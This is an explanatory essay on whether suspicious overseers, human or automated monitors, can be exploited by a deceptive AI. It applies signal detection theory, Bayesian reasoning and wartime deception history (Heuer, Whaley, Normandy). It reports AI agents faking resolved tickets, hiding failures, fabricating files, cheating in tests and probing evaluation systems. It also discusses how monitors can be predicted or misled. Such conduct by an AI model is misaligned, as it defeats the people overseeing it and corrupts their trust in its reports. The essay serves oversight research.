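# Whether suspicious overseers can be exploited by a deceptive AI

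## What does it mean to exploit an overseer's suspicion?

In AI oversight, an overseer (a person, a team or an automated system) checks whether an AI system behaves as it should and steps in when it does not. Suspicion is the obvious precaution against being misled by the system, but people who study espionage and military deception have long doubted that it is as safe as it looks. A target (the party that a deceiver tries to mislead) who expects tricks may react to evidence in ways that a clever deceiver can predict and use. The same worry now applies to overseers of AI systems.

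### Who oversees AI systems

The simplest overseer is a person who approves or refuses each step. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, long worked this way. It runs an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, and by default the agent had to ask the user before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. In a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request in each session. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

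Results like these help explain why monitors now do so much of the oversight. A monitor is an automated overseer, usually a language model or a classifier (a program that sorts its input into categories), that scores another AI's outputs, reasoning or internal states. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call AI monitors the main oversight of the agents that AI companies run internally. Most companies that describe their arrangements combine several kinds of overseer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system. The lowest layer is probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it works). Above them are a language model that reviews the agent, a second agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people.

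In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, lists four things that these overseers can look at: a model's activations, the reasoning it writes while working on a task, its actions, and the messages that agents send each other.

### What counts as deception by an AI

In ordinary speech, deceiving someone requires an intention to mislead, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey led from Peking University, avoids this question by using a functional definition. A system deceives when its signals lead someone to a false belief, that person acts reasonably on the belief, and the action benefits the system or could benefit it. Hallucination, where a model makes things up for lack of ability, doesn't count because the model gains nothing from the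 reader's mistake. The definition doesn't require the signal to be false, so a true statement can count as deception if the system makes it so that a suspicious listener will disbelieve it.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user whose team measured a customer-support agent on how quickly it resolved tickets. The agent learned to mark tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that anything was fixed. A manager who reads this self-report believes the customer has been helped and moves on, and the agent's score goes up. Cases like this, where an agent achieves only the appearance of success, made up 1.9% of the 6,623 failures in the Reddit data. That is a share of complaints, not of all the work agents do, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

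The same thing happens in controlled experiments. When agents in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) could not download a file, most hid the failure from the user. If a later step depended on the file's contents, they often invented a plausible answer, and in a significant share of cases they fabricated the file.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a check that grades an agent's finished task again and compares the result with the agent's final message. If the agent claimed success on a run that the second grading proves a failure, the check counts the claim as a lie, though it establishes only that the report was false, not that the agent knew it. Most overseers likewise can hope to catch false reports but have to guess why the agent made them.

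### Suspicion moves the threshold

Suppose a support agent marks 100 tickets as resolved, and 10 of those reports are false. The base rate of deception, its share of all cases, is then 10%. An overseer reviews the tickets and flags some. Its hit rate is the share of false reports it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of honest reports it flags. Suspicion lowers the overseer's threshold, which is how much evidence it needs before it flags a case. Discrimination is how well the overseer tells false reports from honest ones at any threshold. The table compares three overseers, using invented figures.

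| Overseer | False reports flagged (of 10) | Honest reports flagged (of 90) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 9 | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Suspicious | 8 | 22 | 80% | 24% | 1.5 |
| More discriminating | 8 | 9 | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |

The suspicious overseer has no more information than the ordinary one. It flags reports more readily, so it catches two more false reports but also flags thirteen more honest ones. Of its 30 flags, 8 are right (27%), compared with 6 out of 15 (40%) for the ordinary overseer. Judged by hit rate alone, the suspicious overseer would seem as good as the one in the bottom row. The base rate also matters. If only one report in 100 were false, the suspicious overseer would raise about 24 false alarms and catch at most one false report.

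The last column holds a standard measure from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with judgments of this sort. Picture the overseer giving every report a suspicion score. The scores of honest reports form one bell curve and the scores of false reports form another, somewhat higher up the scale. The threshold is a point on that scale, and the overseer flags everything above it. Discrimination is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

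d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the ordinary overseer this gives 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. For the suspicious one it gives 0.84 − (−0.69), which is again about 1.5. The threshold has slid down the scale and the curves have stayed where they were.

Suspicion could still improve discrimination indirectly, if it made the overseer look harder or think longer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage automated check in which the level of suspicion and the amount of reasoning both change. The first stage gives only a yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". It wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own use and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a set of 52. The second stage rechecks whatever the first has flagged, reasoning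 in writing before it decides. With both stages running, false alarms drop to 0.4% and misses rise to 17%.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses. But d′ calculated from the same figures is roughly 2.9 for the first stage alone and 3.6 for the two together, so the careful second look seems to have improved discrimination as well. That estimate is based on only fifty-two actions, and the agents involved were overeager rather than deceitful. Still, an improvement would make sense, because thinking longer about a case is different from demanding less evidence before condemning it, though people tend to call both vigilance.

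### When the deceiver gains

A deceiver exploits an overseer's suspicion when it does better against that overseer than it would against a less suspicious one with the same information. "Better" refers to what the deceiver is after, such as false tickets that nobody reopens. The comparison is needed because every overseer makes mistakes, so a bad outcome under a suspicious overseer doesn't by itself show exploitation. Let V(s) be the best result that a deceiver can get against an overseer with suspicion s, for a fixed body of information. Exploitation means that V(high) > V(low). V measures the best result because the deceiver may use different tactics against the two overseers.

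The condition about information separates the effect of suspicion from the effects of other changes. An overseer who calls the customers has new evidence, and may do better for that reason alone. Other changes give the overseer less information. The check in Claude Code sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands, because Anthropic did not want the agent's own prose to talk it into a bad decision. This is a kind of distrust, but it works by changing what the overseer reads, so comparing this check with one that reads everything would not isolate the effect of a lower threshold.

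Under the strict test, nobody exploits the suspicious overseer in the table, as long as it has time to investigate every flag. The deceiver does worse, because two false reports get through instead of four. The overseer also makes thirteen more wasted checks, and whether that extra work is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false report does.

Suspicion can also be useless without being exploitable. For example, a wary overseer might ask a model whether it has cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports on asking this of models that had tried to take forbidden shortcuts in security tests. The models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. An overseer who relies on the question learns little, but a deceptive model is no better off than if nobody had asked.

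Now suppose the overseer has time to open only 15 flagged tickets. The ordinary overseer raises 15 flags, opens them all and finds 6 false reports, leaving 4 uncaught. The suspicious one raises 30 flags and, if it picks 15 of them at random, finds 4 false reports on average, leaving 6. The deceiver does better against the more suspicious overseer, which meets the definition, even though it did not try to take advantage of the suspicion. A deceiver that could predict the false alarms might do better still.

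However, the suspicious overseer can avoid this loss by opening the tickets with the highest scores first. It then opens the same 15 tickets as its less suspicious colleague and finds the same 6 false reports, so the deceiver's gain disappears. The threshold and the discrimination are the same in both versions, which differ only in what the overseer does after raising a flag.

### Where the question comes from

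Intelligence scholars took up the problem in the 1970s and early 1980s, when analysts faced two complaints that they were not alert enough. One concerned surprise attacks. In 1976, Abraham Ben-Zvi examined five of them, from Pearl Harbor to the Arab attack on Israel in 1973. Each time, analysts had discounted specific warnings because they clashed with what everyone already believed. He wanted analysts to give such warnings more weight. The other complaint was that CIA analysts were not tough-minded enough and had fallen for long-running Soviet deception about missiles.

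Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, an article from the US Naval Postgraduate School, considered both ideas. Heuer replied to Ben-Zvi that if alarming reports count for more in every case, false alarms will rise too, as in the second row of the table. Ben-Zvi's five cases could not have revealed this because all five ended in an attack, and calculating a false-alarm rate requires cases without one. Heuer also doubted that more alertness would help, because it may lead an analyst to reject the wrong evidence.

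That is one of four routes by which suspicion can end up serving the deceiver:

- The overseer dismisses true evidence, because the evidence does not fit what it already believes.
- It spends its attention on decoys while the real deception goes on elsewhere.
- It stops heeding its own alarms after too many of them have turned out false.
- It acts against the wrong party, and so removes or discredits an honest source while the deceiver carries on.

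The first three are all in Heuer's article in some form. The fourth goes further than the article, which gives examples of people who saw deception where there was none but doesn't cover who gained from the mistake. Under the strict definition, mistakenly shutting down an honest system harms the overseer but counts as exploitation only if some deceiver benefits.

### Why it arises for AI now

AI agents now carry out long tasks with little human attention, and they cannot always be relied on to follow the rules or to admit breaking them. Every model that AISI checked for cheating in its security tests attempted it at least some of the time, although the institute uses the word without implying an intent to deceive. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) observe that using one language model to monitor another has become common, but they find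 that many of the properties that make this work are weakening. In an earlier review, from May 2026, AISI judged that existing techniques largely work well on present systems but expected their foundations to erode.

Automating oversight can also make suspicion more uniform. Analysts in an intelligence service differ in temperament, so one may approve what another would question. A monitor's suspicion can come from a single instruction applied in every session, such as the one to err on the side of blocking. Developers also often build monitors from their own internal models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn point out, so an agent may be closely related to the model that judges it. In principle, this would give the agent an unusually good basis for predicting what the monitor will flag as suspicious. Experiments are needed to determine whether agents can use it.

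## Why might alertness make a target easier to deceive?

Heuer, a former CIA officer, had doubts about alertness because of the role preconceptions play in judgment. He argued that alertness can make a target hold more firmly to what it already believes, which helps any deceiver who wants it to keep those beliefs.

### The argument in four steps

Intelligence analysts work with ambiguous evidence, which reaches them in small pieces while their superiors press for an early judgment. Laboratory studies of perception suggest that people rely heavily on their expectations under these conditions, and that a first impression formed from poor evidence tends to survive the arrival of better evidence. Preconceptions therefore have a strong hold on an analyst before anyone mentions deception. According to Heuer, alertness to deception then often works as follows:

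1. The analyst becomes more sceptical of all the evidence, since any of it might be planted.
2. Evidence that the analyst doubts counts for less.
3. Something still has to settle the question, so preconceptions play a greater part, and there is no particular reason to think they are right.
4. When the analyst dismisses some of the evidence as deceptive, it is almost certainly the evidence that does not fit those preconceptions.

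Suppose a general expects an attack from the north. The enemy plans to attack from the south and has planted signs of a northern attack. A scout then reports troops gathering in the south. A general who had never thought about deception might be puzzled and send someone to look. A general on guard against tricks can readily explain the southern troops as a ploy to draw him away from the north. He is right that the enemy is deceiving him, but he dismisses the true report and believes the planted signs.

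People revise a belief when they notice that new evidence conflicts with it. If they can explain the evidence to their own satisfaction, they feel little need to revise the belief, and a target who is alert to deception can explain almost any evidence as a trick. Heuer set out this argument most clearly in an earlier version, his chapter in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (1980), by Daniel, Herbig and colleagues.

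Heuer also compared the alert analyst to a magician's audience. The spectators know that the magician will try to fool them, so they watch closely, and the magician uses their alertness to steer where they look. This mechanism differs from the four steps because it concerns attention rather than belief. The spectators never see the important movement, so they have nothing to explain away. A magician controls the stage and the audience has to stay seated, so the comparison somewhat overstates the deceiver's advantage over an overseer that can open an agent's files whenever it likes.

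### Why deception explains too much

Alertness would do less harm if people were good at judging when deception is likely, but Heuer gave several reasons to think that they see it too readily. One is that people remember successful deceptions, which historians write about, more easily than the occasions when an army could have used a trick and didn't. People who estimate how common deception is by recalling examples will therefore tend to guess too high, although the feeling that "it can't happen to me" may lower their estimates.

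Deception is also a satisfying explanation. Governments often do puzzling things by accident, because someone carried out an order badly, or because two departments wanted different things. People prefer to see a plan behind such events, and deception is an especially orderly plan. The explanation also fits the common habit of attributing an enemy's behaviour to its character and overlooking its circumstances.

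Once an analyst assumes deception, almost any evidence will fit. Heuer called the deception hypothesis "almost immune to disconfirmation" and saw this problem in the CIA's attempts to decide whether the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko was genuine. In another of his examples, the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, announced in November 1977 that he intended to visit Jerusalem. The offer was sincere and about as strong as evidence of peaceful intentions can be, but Israeli military intelligence judged that it was most likely a cover for an attack.

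We can use probability theory to separate the reasonable part of this way of thinking from the mistake. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent is misbehaving, then inspects the agent's log and finds nothing wrong. An honest agent would produce a clean log 95% of the time. If a misbehaving agent would do so only 20% of the time, the overseer should lower its estimate from 30% to about 8%. But if a misbehaving agent would doctor its log, and so also produce a clean one 95% of the time, the estimate should stay at 30%. It is therefore reasonable for an overseer to disregard a clean log from an agent that can edit it.

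An overseer makes a mistake if it counts a clean log as a sign of guilt without asking what a dirty log would have meant. Its estimate of the probability of guilt before the inspection has to equal the average of its possible estimates afterward, weighted by how likely each result is. So a clean log can raise suspicion only if a dirty one would have lowered it. An overseer that would have become more suspicious whatever it found isn't basing its suspicion on what the log contains.

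### The 1980 paradox and the 1981 version

Heuer stated a stronger form of the argument in the report by Daniel and colleagues: "The more alert we are to deception, the more likely we are to be ..." He called this a paradox. Michael Handel, a scholar of surprise attack, later quoted the sentence from a paper Heuer gave at a conference in March 1980.

In the report, the paragraph after this sentence limits the claim to deceptions that exploit and reinforce what the target already believes. If the deceiver instead wants to confuse the target or change its mind, the target does better to ignore the evidence and keep its preconceptions. The claim still covers many cases, since 79% of the deceptions in Barton Whaley's historical survey exploited the target's preconceptions.

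The advice about confusion seems doubtful, though. Daniel and colleagues distinguish deceptions that make a target certain of something false from deceptions that only leave it unsure what to believe. An unsure target may delay its decision while it waits for better information, which gives the deceiver time to prepare. A target that stands by its preconception avoids the delay, but one that has learned to doubt everything may wait longest. In that case, alertness would help a deceiver who had planted no particular false belief. In his own conclusions in the report, Heuer lists the creation of "ambiguity and doubt" among the aims that human biases favour.

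The paradox does not appear in Heuer's 1981 article. He wrote there that alertness presumably leads analysts to review the evidence more carefully, which may be useful up to a point. Analysts who have never seriously considered deception may notice overlooked information simply because they start to consider it. He thought further alertness often has no value and can do harm. The abstract says only that heightened alertness is "often insufficient", which does not imply that it makes things worse.

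In 1981 Heuer also weakened other claims from the 1980 chapter. According to the chapter, the deception hypothesis becomes almost impossible to disprove once someone has raised it as a serious possibility. In 1981 Heuer said this happens only once someone has assumed deception. The chapter also concluded that analysts are generally predisposed to see deception. A year later Heuer reported that people who knew American intelligence disagreed about whether its analysts were too sensitive to deception or not sensitive enough, and that nobody could measure this objectively. He added that analysts and decision makers often resist thinking about deception, because taking it seriously undermines what little evidence they have and makes a useful conclusion harder to reach.

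Neither version cites an experiment that compares alert people with unsuspecting ones. Heuer inferred the effect of alertness from laboratory work on perception, memory and estimation, and he acknowledged that such findings may not carry over to intelligence work. The paradox is therefore a prediction from psychology, and it could fail at any of the four steps.

### How doubt changes the weight of a report

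Part of the argument is that doubt leads a target to decide based on its preconceptions. We can test this claim with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is secretly plotting to sabotage a project. A second agent then reports a plot. If there is a plot, the chance of such a report is 0.9. If there isn't, the chance is 0.1, so the report is nine times likelier in the one case than in the other. An overseer that trusts the source calculates:

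P(plot, given the report) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

Now suppose the overseer is wary of the second agent. It gives the source only a 30% chance of being reliable and otherwise treats the report as a coin toss, which would come out as "plot" half the time whatever the truth. The chance of the report if there is a plot becomes 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. If there is no plot, it becomes 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38. The result is:

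P(plot, given the report) = (0.1 × 0.62) / (0.1 × 0.62 + 0.9 × 0.38) ≈ 0.15

| How the overseer treats the source | Chance of the report if there is a plot | Chance of the report if there is no plot | Estimate after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts it fully | 0.90 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Thinks it 30% reliable | 0.62 | 0.38 | 15% |
| Rejects it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |

The wary overseer ends up close to where it started, as the argument predicts. Real analysts may do worse. Heuer cited experiments in which people seldom discounted a doubtful source in proportion to its unreliability. They decided whether it was reliable, then either believed it completely or ignored it. An analyst who does this with a source that is 30% reliable will probably get the result in the bottom row.

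If the source is only 30% reliable, 15% is the correct estimate and the overseer's doubt has done no harm. The overseer loses out when the source is more reliable than it thinks. If the source is sound, a plot exists, and an overseer investigates whenever its estimate passes 40%, the trusting overseer will investigate but the wary one won't, which meets the strict definition of exploitation. The wary overseer would need four such reports from separate sources to pass 40%.

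The four steps include only the loss of trust, but an overseer that expects deception should also think a plot more likely from the start. If alertness doubled its initial estimate to 20%, the discounted report would raise that to 29%. It would have to start at 38% to reach the trusting overseer's 50%. Alertness can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the higher initial estimate outweighs the lower trust in whoever reports a plot.

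In these examples, doubt slows the overseer's learning without pushing it in the wrong direction. Selective doubt is more dangerous. If a third agent reports that there is no plot, and its report is exactly as strong as the alarming one, an overseer that believes both reports returns to its original 10%, as does one that discounts both equally. But an overseer that accepts the reassuring report and dismisses the alarming one as a trick ends up at about 1%, much surer that nothing is wrong even though the evidence was balanced. The 1980 paradox depends on this kind of reasoning. Without selective doubt, an alert overseer may miss a deception that a trusting one would have caught, but it won't become more confident in the deceiver's story than it was at the start.

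### When the argument fails

The argument works only if the overseer's preconception is wrong. Suppose an overseer is 80% sure that there is a plot, and is right, but a false report now denies it. If this report carries the same nine-to-one weight, an overseer that trusts the source drops to 31%, while one that thinks the source is 30% reliable drops only to 71%. Doubt protects the overseer here, which fits Heuer's view that the same mental habits that help a deceiver reinforce a belief hinder one who has to change it.

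A deceiver needs a fair idea of what the target believes, which can be hard to get. People who plan deceptions tend to overestimate how clear their messages are, and targets miss clues or give weight to details that the planner thought trivial. *Psychological Vulnerabilities to Deception* (Yuill et al.) likewise holds that deceptions exploiting biases are more likely to work than others but never certain to. A planner's misjudgments matter less when the target already half believes the false story, because the target will then interpret even a badly made signal in the deceiver's favour.

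The argument also works only if the overseer doubts everything equally or doubts the wrong things. An overseer can instead direct its doubt at the channels the suspect controls. For example, the earlier overseer that starts at 10% might have two pieces of evidence. A server record that the agent cannot alter points to sabotage, with the same nine-to-one weight as before. The agent itself reports that all is well, as would 90% of honest agents and 30% of saboteurs.

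| What the overseer doubts | Estimate that there is a plot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| Both sources, as 30% reliable | 11% |
| Only the agent's report, which it ignores | 50% |

General suspicion leaves this overseer with a lower estimate than plain trust does, because the overseer then discounts most of the evidence in the server record. Directed suspicion gives the highest estimate of the three.

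*Telling FIBS* (2026) suggests that the choice of channel matters in practice. It compares several ways of catching AI agents in sabotage, including asking the agent, having a separate language model (Kimi K3) monitor it, and using probes of its activations. With every method set to a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than either the Kimi K3 monitor or the agent's self-report. For one large agent, the gap between a probe and the Kimi K3 monitor was 25 to 28 percentage points. Since the false-alarm rate was the same for every method, a lower threshold cannot explain the extra catches.

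An agent chooses the words of its self-report but probably has much less control over its activations, so the probes' advantage is roughly what one would expect if overseers should direct their doubt at the channels a deceiver controls. But the probes did far worse on the smallest models. On a measure that covers all possible thresholds, their performance was also closer to that of the monitors, which they beat for two of the three largest models.

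Directed doubt works only if at least one good channel is outside the deceiver's control. Deception planners have long advised controlling as many of the target's channels as possible. Heuer thought psychology supported this advice, because people put more confidence in a little consistent evidence than in a larger amount that includes some contradictions. If the deceiver controls everything the overseer sees, an overseer that doubts those channels has only its preconceptions to rely on, and the argument that alertness makes it easier to deceive applies in full.

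### What an AI overseer believes beforehand

An intelligence analyst's preconceptions build up over years and are hard to inspect. A monitor's preconceptions come from its training, its instructions and the examples its developers used to adjust it, and some of them are written down. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), for instance, uses the language model GPT-5-Nano to decide whether another model's answers are deceptive. The monitor receives the question, a reference for judging the answer, and the other model's written reasoning and final answer. Its instructions define deception as an attempt to cause or preserve a materially false belief, and they require the monitor to identify that belief and the evidence that the model misled deliberately. A false statement does not automatically count as deception, and neither does reasoning in which the model considers deception and then rejects it.

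These rules are sensible, and they allow for deception by selective use of true statements, but they also fix in advance what deception looks like. A monitor that follows them needs signs of intent, so it would probably clear a model that misled deliberately but left no such signs. Developers cannot easily check whether rules like these describe deception accurately. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the examples they would need, ones they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They find several workarounds useful but insufficient on their own.

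The monitor that AISI uses to look for cheating in its tests illustrates the difficulty. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by trying it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. This check is reasonable, but it can only measure misses among the kinds of cheating that people already know how to recognise, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. In one test, which was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, which does not depend on anyone's assumptions about how models cheat in tests.

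Making a monitor more suspicious does not correct its mistaken beliefs, but it does not automatically make the monitor easier to deceive either. If a deception looks exactly like honest work to the monitor, the monitor will flag both equally often. It catches 10% of these deceptions when its false-alarm rate is 10%, and 24% if greater suspicion raises that rate to 24%. The extra catches are luck, but the deceiver gains nothing from the added suspicion. For suspicion to make the monitor easier to deceive, it would have to change how the monitor interprets evidence, for example by leading it to dismiss an unexpected warning as a decoy.

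Developers can guard against this by never showing a monitor the source that might mislead it, an option that managers of human analysts did not have. Heuer warned that an impression tends to persist even after people learn that the evidence behind it was false, so that an agency may go on believing what a double agent told it after it has found him out. Telling an analyst to disregard a source may therefore come too late. The automated check in Claude Code avoids this problem with the agent's own prose because it never sees it.

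## What happened when deceivers faced targets that expected deception?

Heuer based his warning about alertness on laboratory psychology. The wars of the twentieth century provide historical evidence, because armies repeatedly deceived each other, often when the target knew that deception was possible. Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) was the first systematic attempt to count the results.

### How often deception worked

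Whaley, then a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found 68 campaigns and major battles in sixteen wars between 1914 and 1968 that opened with deception, surprise or both. In 79% of the cases, the deception exploited the target's preconceptions. According to Heuer, deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone attempted it.

The success rate is slightly lower in Whaley's main table, where 49 of 56 deceptions (88%) went together with surprise. The gap probably comes from Germany's plan to invade Britain in 1940, which seems to account for two of the other seven. Elsewhere in the book, Whaley treats these two as successful, although there was no attack to surprise anyone. Adding them gives 51 of 56 (91%).

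Whaley found that the targets had some more or less specific warning in every case, and a few warnings were remarkably exact. In late May 1941, an informant told Louis Lochner, head of the Associated Press bureau in Berlin, that the Germans would march into Russia at three in the morning on the fourth Sunday in June, which was the day they invaded.

Experience in deceiving others did not protect a target either. Whaley concluded that the deceiver is "almost always successful regardless of the sophistication of his victim". His main example is Britain, whose planners were the most accomplished deceivers of the Second World War. From September 1940, Britain kept some 25 divisions at home for about eighteen months, waiting for an invasion that Hitler no longer intended. Almeshekah and Spafford (2014), in *Planning and Integrating Deception into Computer Security Defenses*, quote Whaley's conclusion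 to argue for using deception to protect computers.

None of this shows that suspicion harmed the targets. Whaley recorded what the attackers did and whether it surprised anyone, but not how suspicious each target was. An army can be good at tricks and still trust its own intelligence reports. His figures do suggest that knowing about deception in general was a poor defence. He thought reminders to stay alert were useless because they give no practical guidance on how to avoid being fooled. This view is milder than Heuer's 1980 paradox, in which alertness makes matters worse.

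The CIA's research office went further into the role of preconceptions in 1980, using a collection of 232 engagements. It was interested in a rule that deception planners call Magruder's principle, which says that it is easier to help an opponent keep a belief than to change it. A planner should therefore find out what the target already thinks and build the deception around that. The comparison covers 131 of the engagements:

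| The deception | Engagements | Surprise | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the target's beliefs | 110 | 106 | 96% |
| Did not match them | 21 | 17 | 81% |

Fisher's exact test, a method for small samples, gives a probability of about 0.02 for a gap this large if matching made no difference. The principle therefore has some support, though the result depends on only eight failures. But deceptions that went against the target's beliefs still produced surprise four times out of five, so a deceiver can evidently succeed without a helpful preconception. Hindsight may also have affected the coding, because a historian who knows that a deception worked will more easily see how it fit the victim's beliefs. The two collections probably overlap substantially, so the CIA's figures are not an independent test of Whaley's.

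A deceiver that has no preconception to exploit can threaten several places at once. In Whaley's data, the target misjudged the place of attack in 53% of operations that threatened one place, 73% of those that threatened two, 85% of those that threatened three or four, and all seven of those that threatened five or more. A target that suspects a trick can try to guard every place, but Whaley reckoned that its strength would have to exceed its enemy's by a factor equal to the number of options. To cover three options, for example, it would need three times its enemy's strength.

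### Ten sets of captured plans

In ten of Whaley's cases, the target received detailed plans of the attack beforehand. The attacker had planted false plans in five of these cases and had accidentally lost real ones in the other five.

| Operation | Whose plans | Genuine? | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Battle of Gaza, 1917 | British | No | Believed them |
| St. Mihiel, 1918 | American | No | Believed them |
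| Alam el Halfa, 1942 | British | No | Believed them |
| Sicily, 1943 | British | No | Believed them |
| Bavarian Redoubt, 1945 | German | No | Believed them |
| Warsaw, 1920 | Polish | Yes | Rejected them |
| Belgium, 1940 | German | Yes | Rejected them |
| France, 1940 | German | Yes | Rejected them |
| Soviet Union, 1941 | German | Yes | Rejected them |
| Summer offensive in Russia, 1942 | German | Yes | Believed them |

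If we treat the targets as overseers whose job was to flag fakes, they flagged none of the fake plans and 80% of the genuine ones. They were right about one captured plan in ten, whereas believing every plan or rejecting every plan would have made them right about five.

Ten cases are few enough that chance might explain this pattern. The targets rejected four of the ten plans, and all four were genuine. There are 210 ways to choose four plans from ten. Five of these contain only genuine plans, and another five contain only fakes, which would be just as lopsided. If authenticity had nothing to do with belief, the probability of a result this lopsided would therefore be 10 in 210, or about 0.05. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that the two are related.

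The ten cases also include the same German offensive twice, as Belgium and France in 1940, although counting it once leaves the probability unchanged. The exception in the last row is doubtful too. Later histories report that Stalin dismissed the captured plans for the 1942 offensive, even though officers nearer the front took them seriously. If Stalin's judgment is the one that counts, the targets were wrong in all ten cases and the probability drops below 0.01.

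A low threshold for suspicion cannot explain results like these. If fakes looked even slightly more suspect than real plans, the hit rate would be higher than the false-alarm rate. Here the false-alarm rate was much higher, so the fakes must have looked more authentic than the real plans. This may be because forgers choose a story that the target will find plausible and think hard about how the papers should reach him. Nobody does this for papers that an officer loses by mistake, and those papers may describe an attack that the target thinks unlikely.

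Preconceptions explain much of the result, but suspicion also mattered because it gave the targets a reason to discard the real plans. Readers who had never heard of planted documents would have fallen for the same five fakes, but they would probably have taken the five real plans seriously. On these ten documents, the attackers therefore did better against suspicious targets than they would have against trusting ones. This is about as close as the historical record comes to the strict definition of exploitation. The comparison assumes that the forgers would have done the same against a trusting target, which seems likely enough, since the fakes already worked every time.

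Half of the plans were fake, so it was reasonable for an officer to start out suspicious and give a captured plan an even chance of being false. His mistake was in judging which plans were fake.

Other cases support the same conclusion. *Psychological Vulnerabilities to Deception, for Use in Computer Security* (Yuill, Denning and Feer, 2007) draws on the CIA's research to report that Allied plans fell into German hands a number of times in the Second World War, and that the Germans often dismissed them as deceptions. None of Whaley's ten cases is of this kind, so these are additional examples. We can't calculate a rate from them, though, without knowing how many plans the Germans believed.

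### What the surveys leave out

Whaley's way of collecting cases probably made deception look more successful than it was. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, he recalled that only six of the events were already labelled as deceptions when he found them. About halfway through the work, he began looking closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise, following up even faint hints. This is a sensible way to discover forgotten deceptions but a poor way to measure how often they work, because it will find more of the deceptions that produced surprise and miss some of those that failed.

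The survey also covers only operations that took place, so it omits any attack that a commander cancelled because the enemy had seen through his plan. Whaley took his cases from the standard and official histories, which makes them a convenience sample. He believed that his list of strategic cases was nearly complete, but it could include only cases that those histories mention.

Operation COCKADE has no entry of its own among the 68 cases, because no landing followed it. In 1943 the British pretended to prepare landings in western Europe, hoping to hold German troops there and draw the German air force into battle. Historians now generally regard the operation as a failure, because the Germans hardly reacted to the sham invasion and moved forces out of the west that year. In discussing the economics of deception, Whaley credits it with tying down perhaps 30 of the nearly 50 German divisions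 in France and the Low Countries. But Germany would have needed a large garrison in France anyway, and Whaley does not explain how he separated the deception's effect from that need.

These gaps make the 91% figure hard to use as an estimate of a deceiver's chances of success. It better supports the weaker claim that deception has often worked against capable opponents who had been warned. The gaps weaken the result about captured plans less, because the same target had to judge real and false documents by much the same means, but a fake that the target quietly threw away may have left no record.

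### Suspicion that deceivers put to use

Individual cases can sometimes show whether a deceiver meant to use the target's suspicion, which statistics of this sort cannot. The best-known case is the Allied landing in Normandy in June 1944. Hitler and almost all his senior advisers expected the invasion in the Pas-de-Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, and the Allies knew this from intercepted messages. The Allies invented an army group in south-east England that seemed to be waiting to cross to the Pas-de-Calais.

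The Allies could not hide the Normandy landing once it had begun, so they encouraged the Germans to take it for a feint, meant to lure troops away from Calais before the main attack there. Three days after the landing, Juan Pujol, a British-controlled double agent whom the Germans trusted, sent them a long report with this interpretation. According to Whaley, nineteen German divisions stayed near Calais until 66 days after the landing.

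The German commanders were right that the Allies were deceiving them and that armies use feints, but they mistook the real landing for the feint. If they had taken the Normandy attack at face value, they would have had more reason to send those divisions west. Suspicion was probably only part of the explanation, however. The imaginary army group would have worried a cautious general even if he thought the Normandy landing was serious, because a second landing could have followed it.

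Germany had deceived the Soviet Union in a similar way in 1941. It could not hide some three million soldiers near the Soviet border, so it spread the story that the build-up was a trick to make Britain relax before a German invasion across the Channel. Stalin suspected the British of trying to drag him into a war with Germany. When Churchill warned him of the danger that April, he took the warning as a provocation, and he dismissed many reports from his own agents in much the same way.

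Stalin was far less sceptical of German reassurances. Heuer's paradox depends on this kind of selective doubt. Whaley cites the German invasion as a case where the victim becomes "the unwitting agent of his own surprise", so that further warnings cannot help. The Germans wrote the cover story, but they did not create Stalin's distrust of Britain, which was much older than their plan and worked in their favour.

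The clearest case comes from Italy in the summer of 1944, when the Allies were preparing to attack the Gothic Line, a belt of German defences across the north of the country. They planned to attack in the central mountains and led the Germans to expect them on the Adriatic coast. Then they moved the real attack to the Adriatic, so their deception now pointed to the right place. According to Whaley, Field Marshal Alexander deliberately revealed the deception to the Germans. Once the Germans knew that the earlier signs of an Adriatic attack were false, they had good reason to dismiss the new ones.

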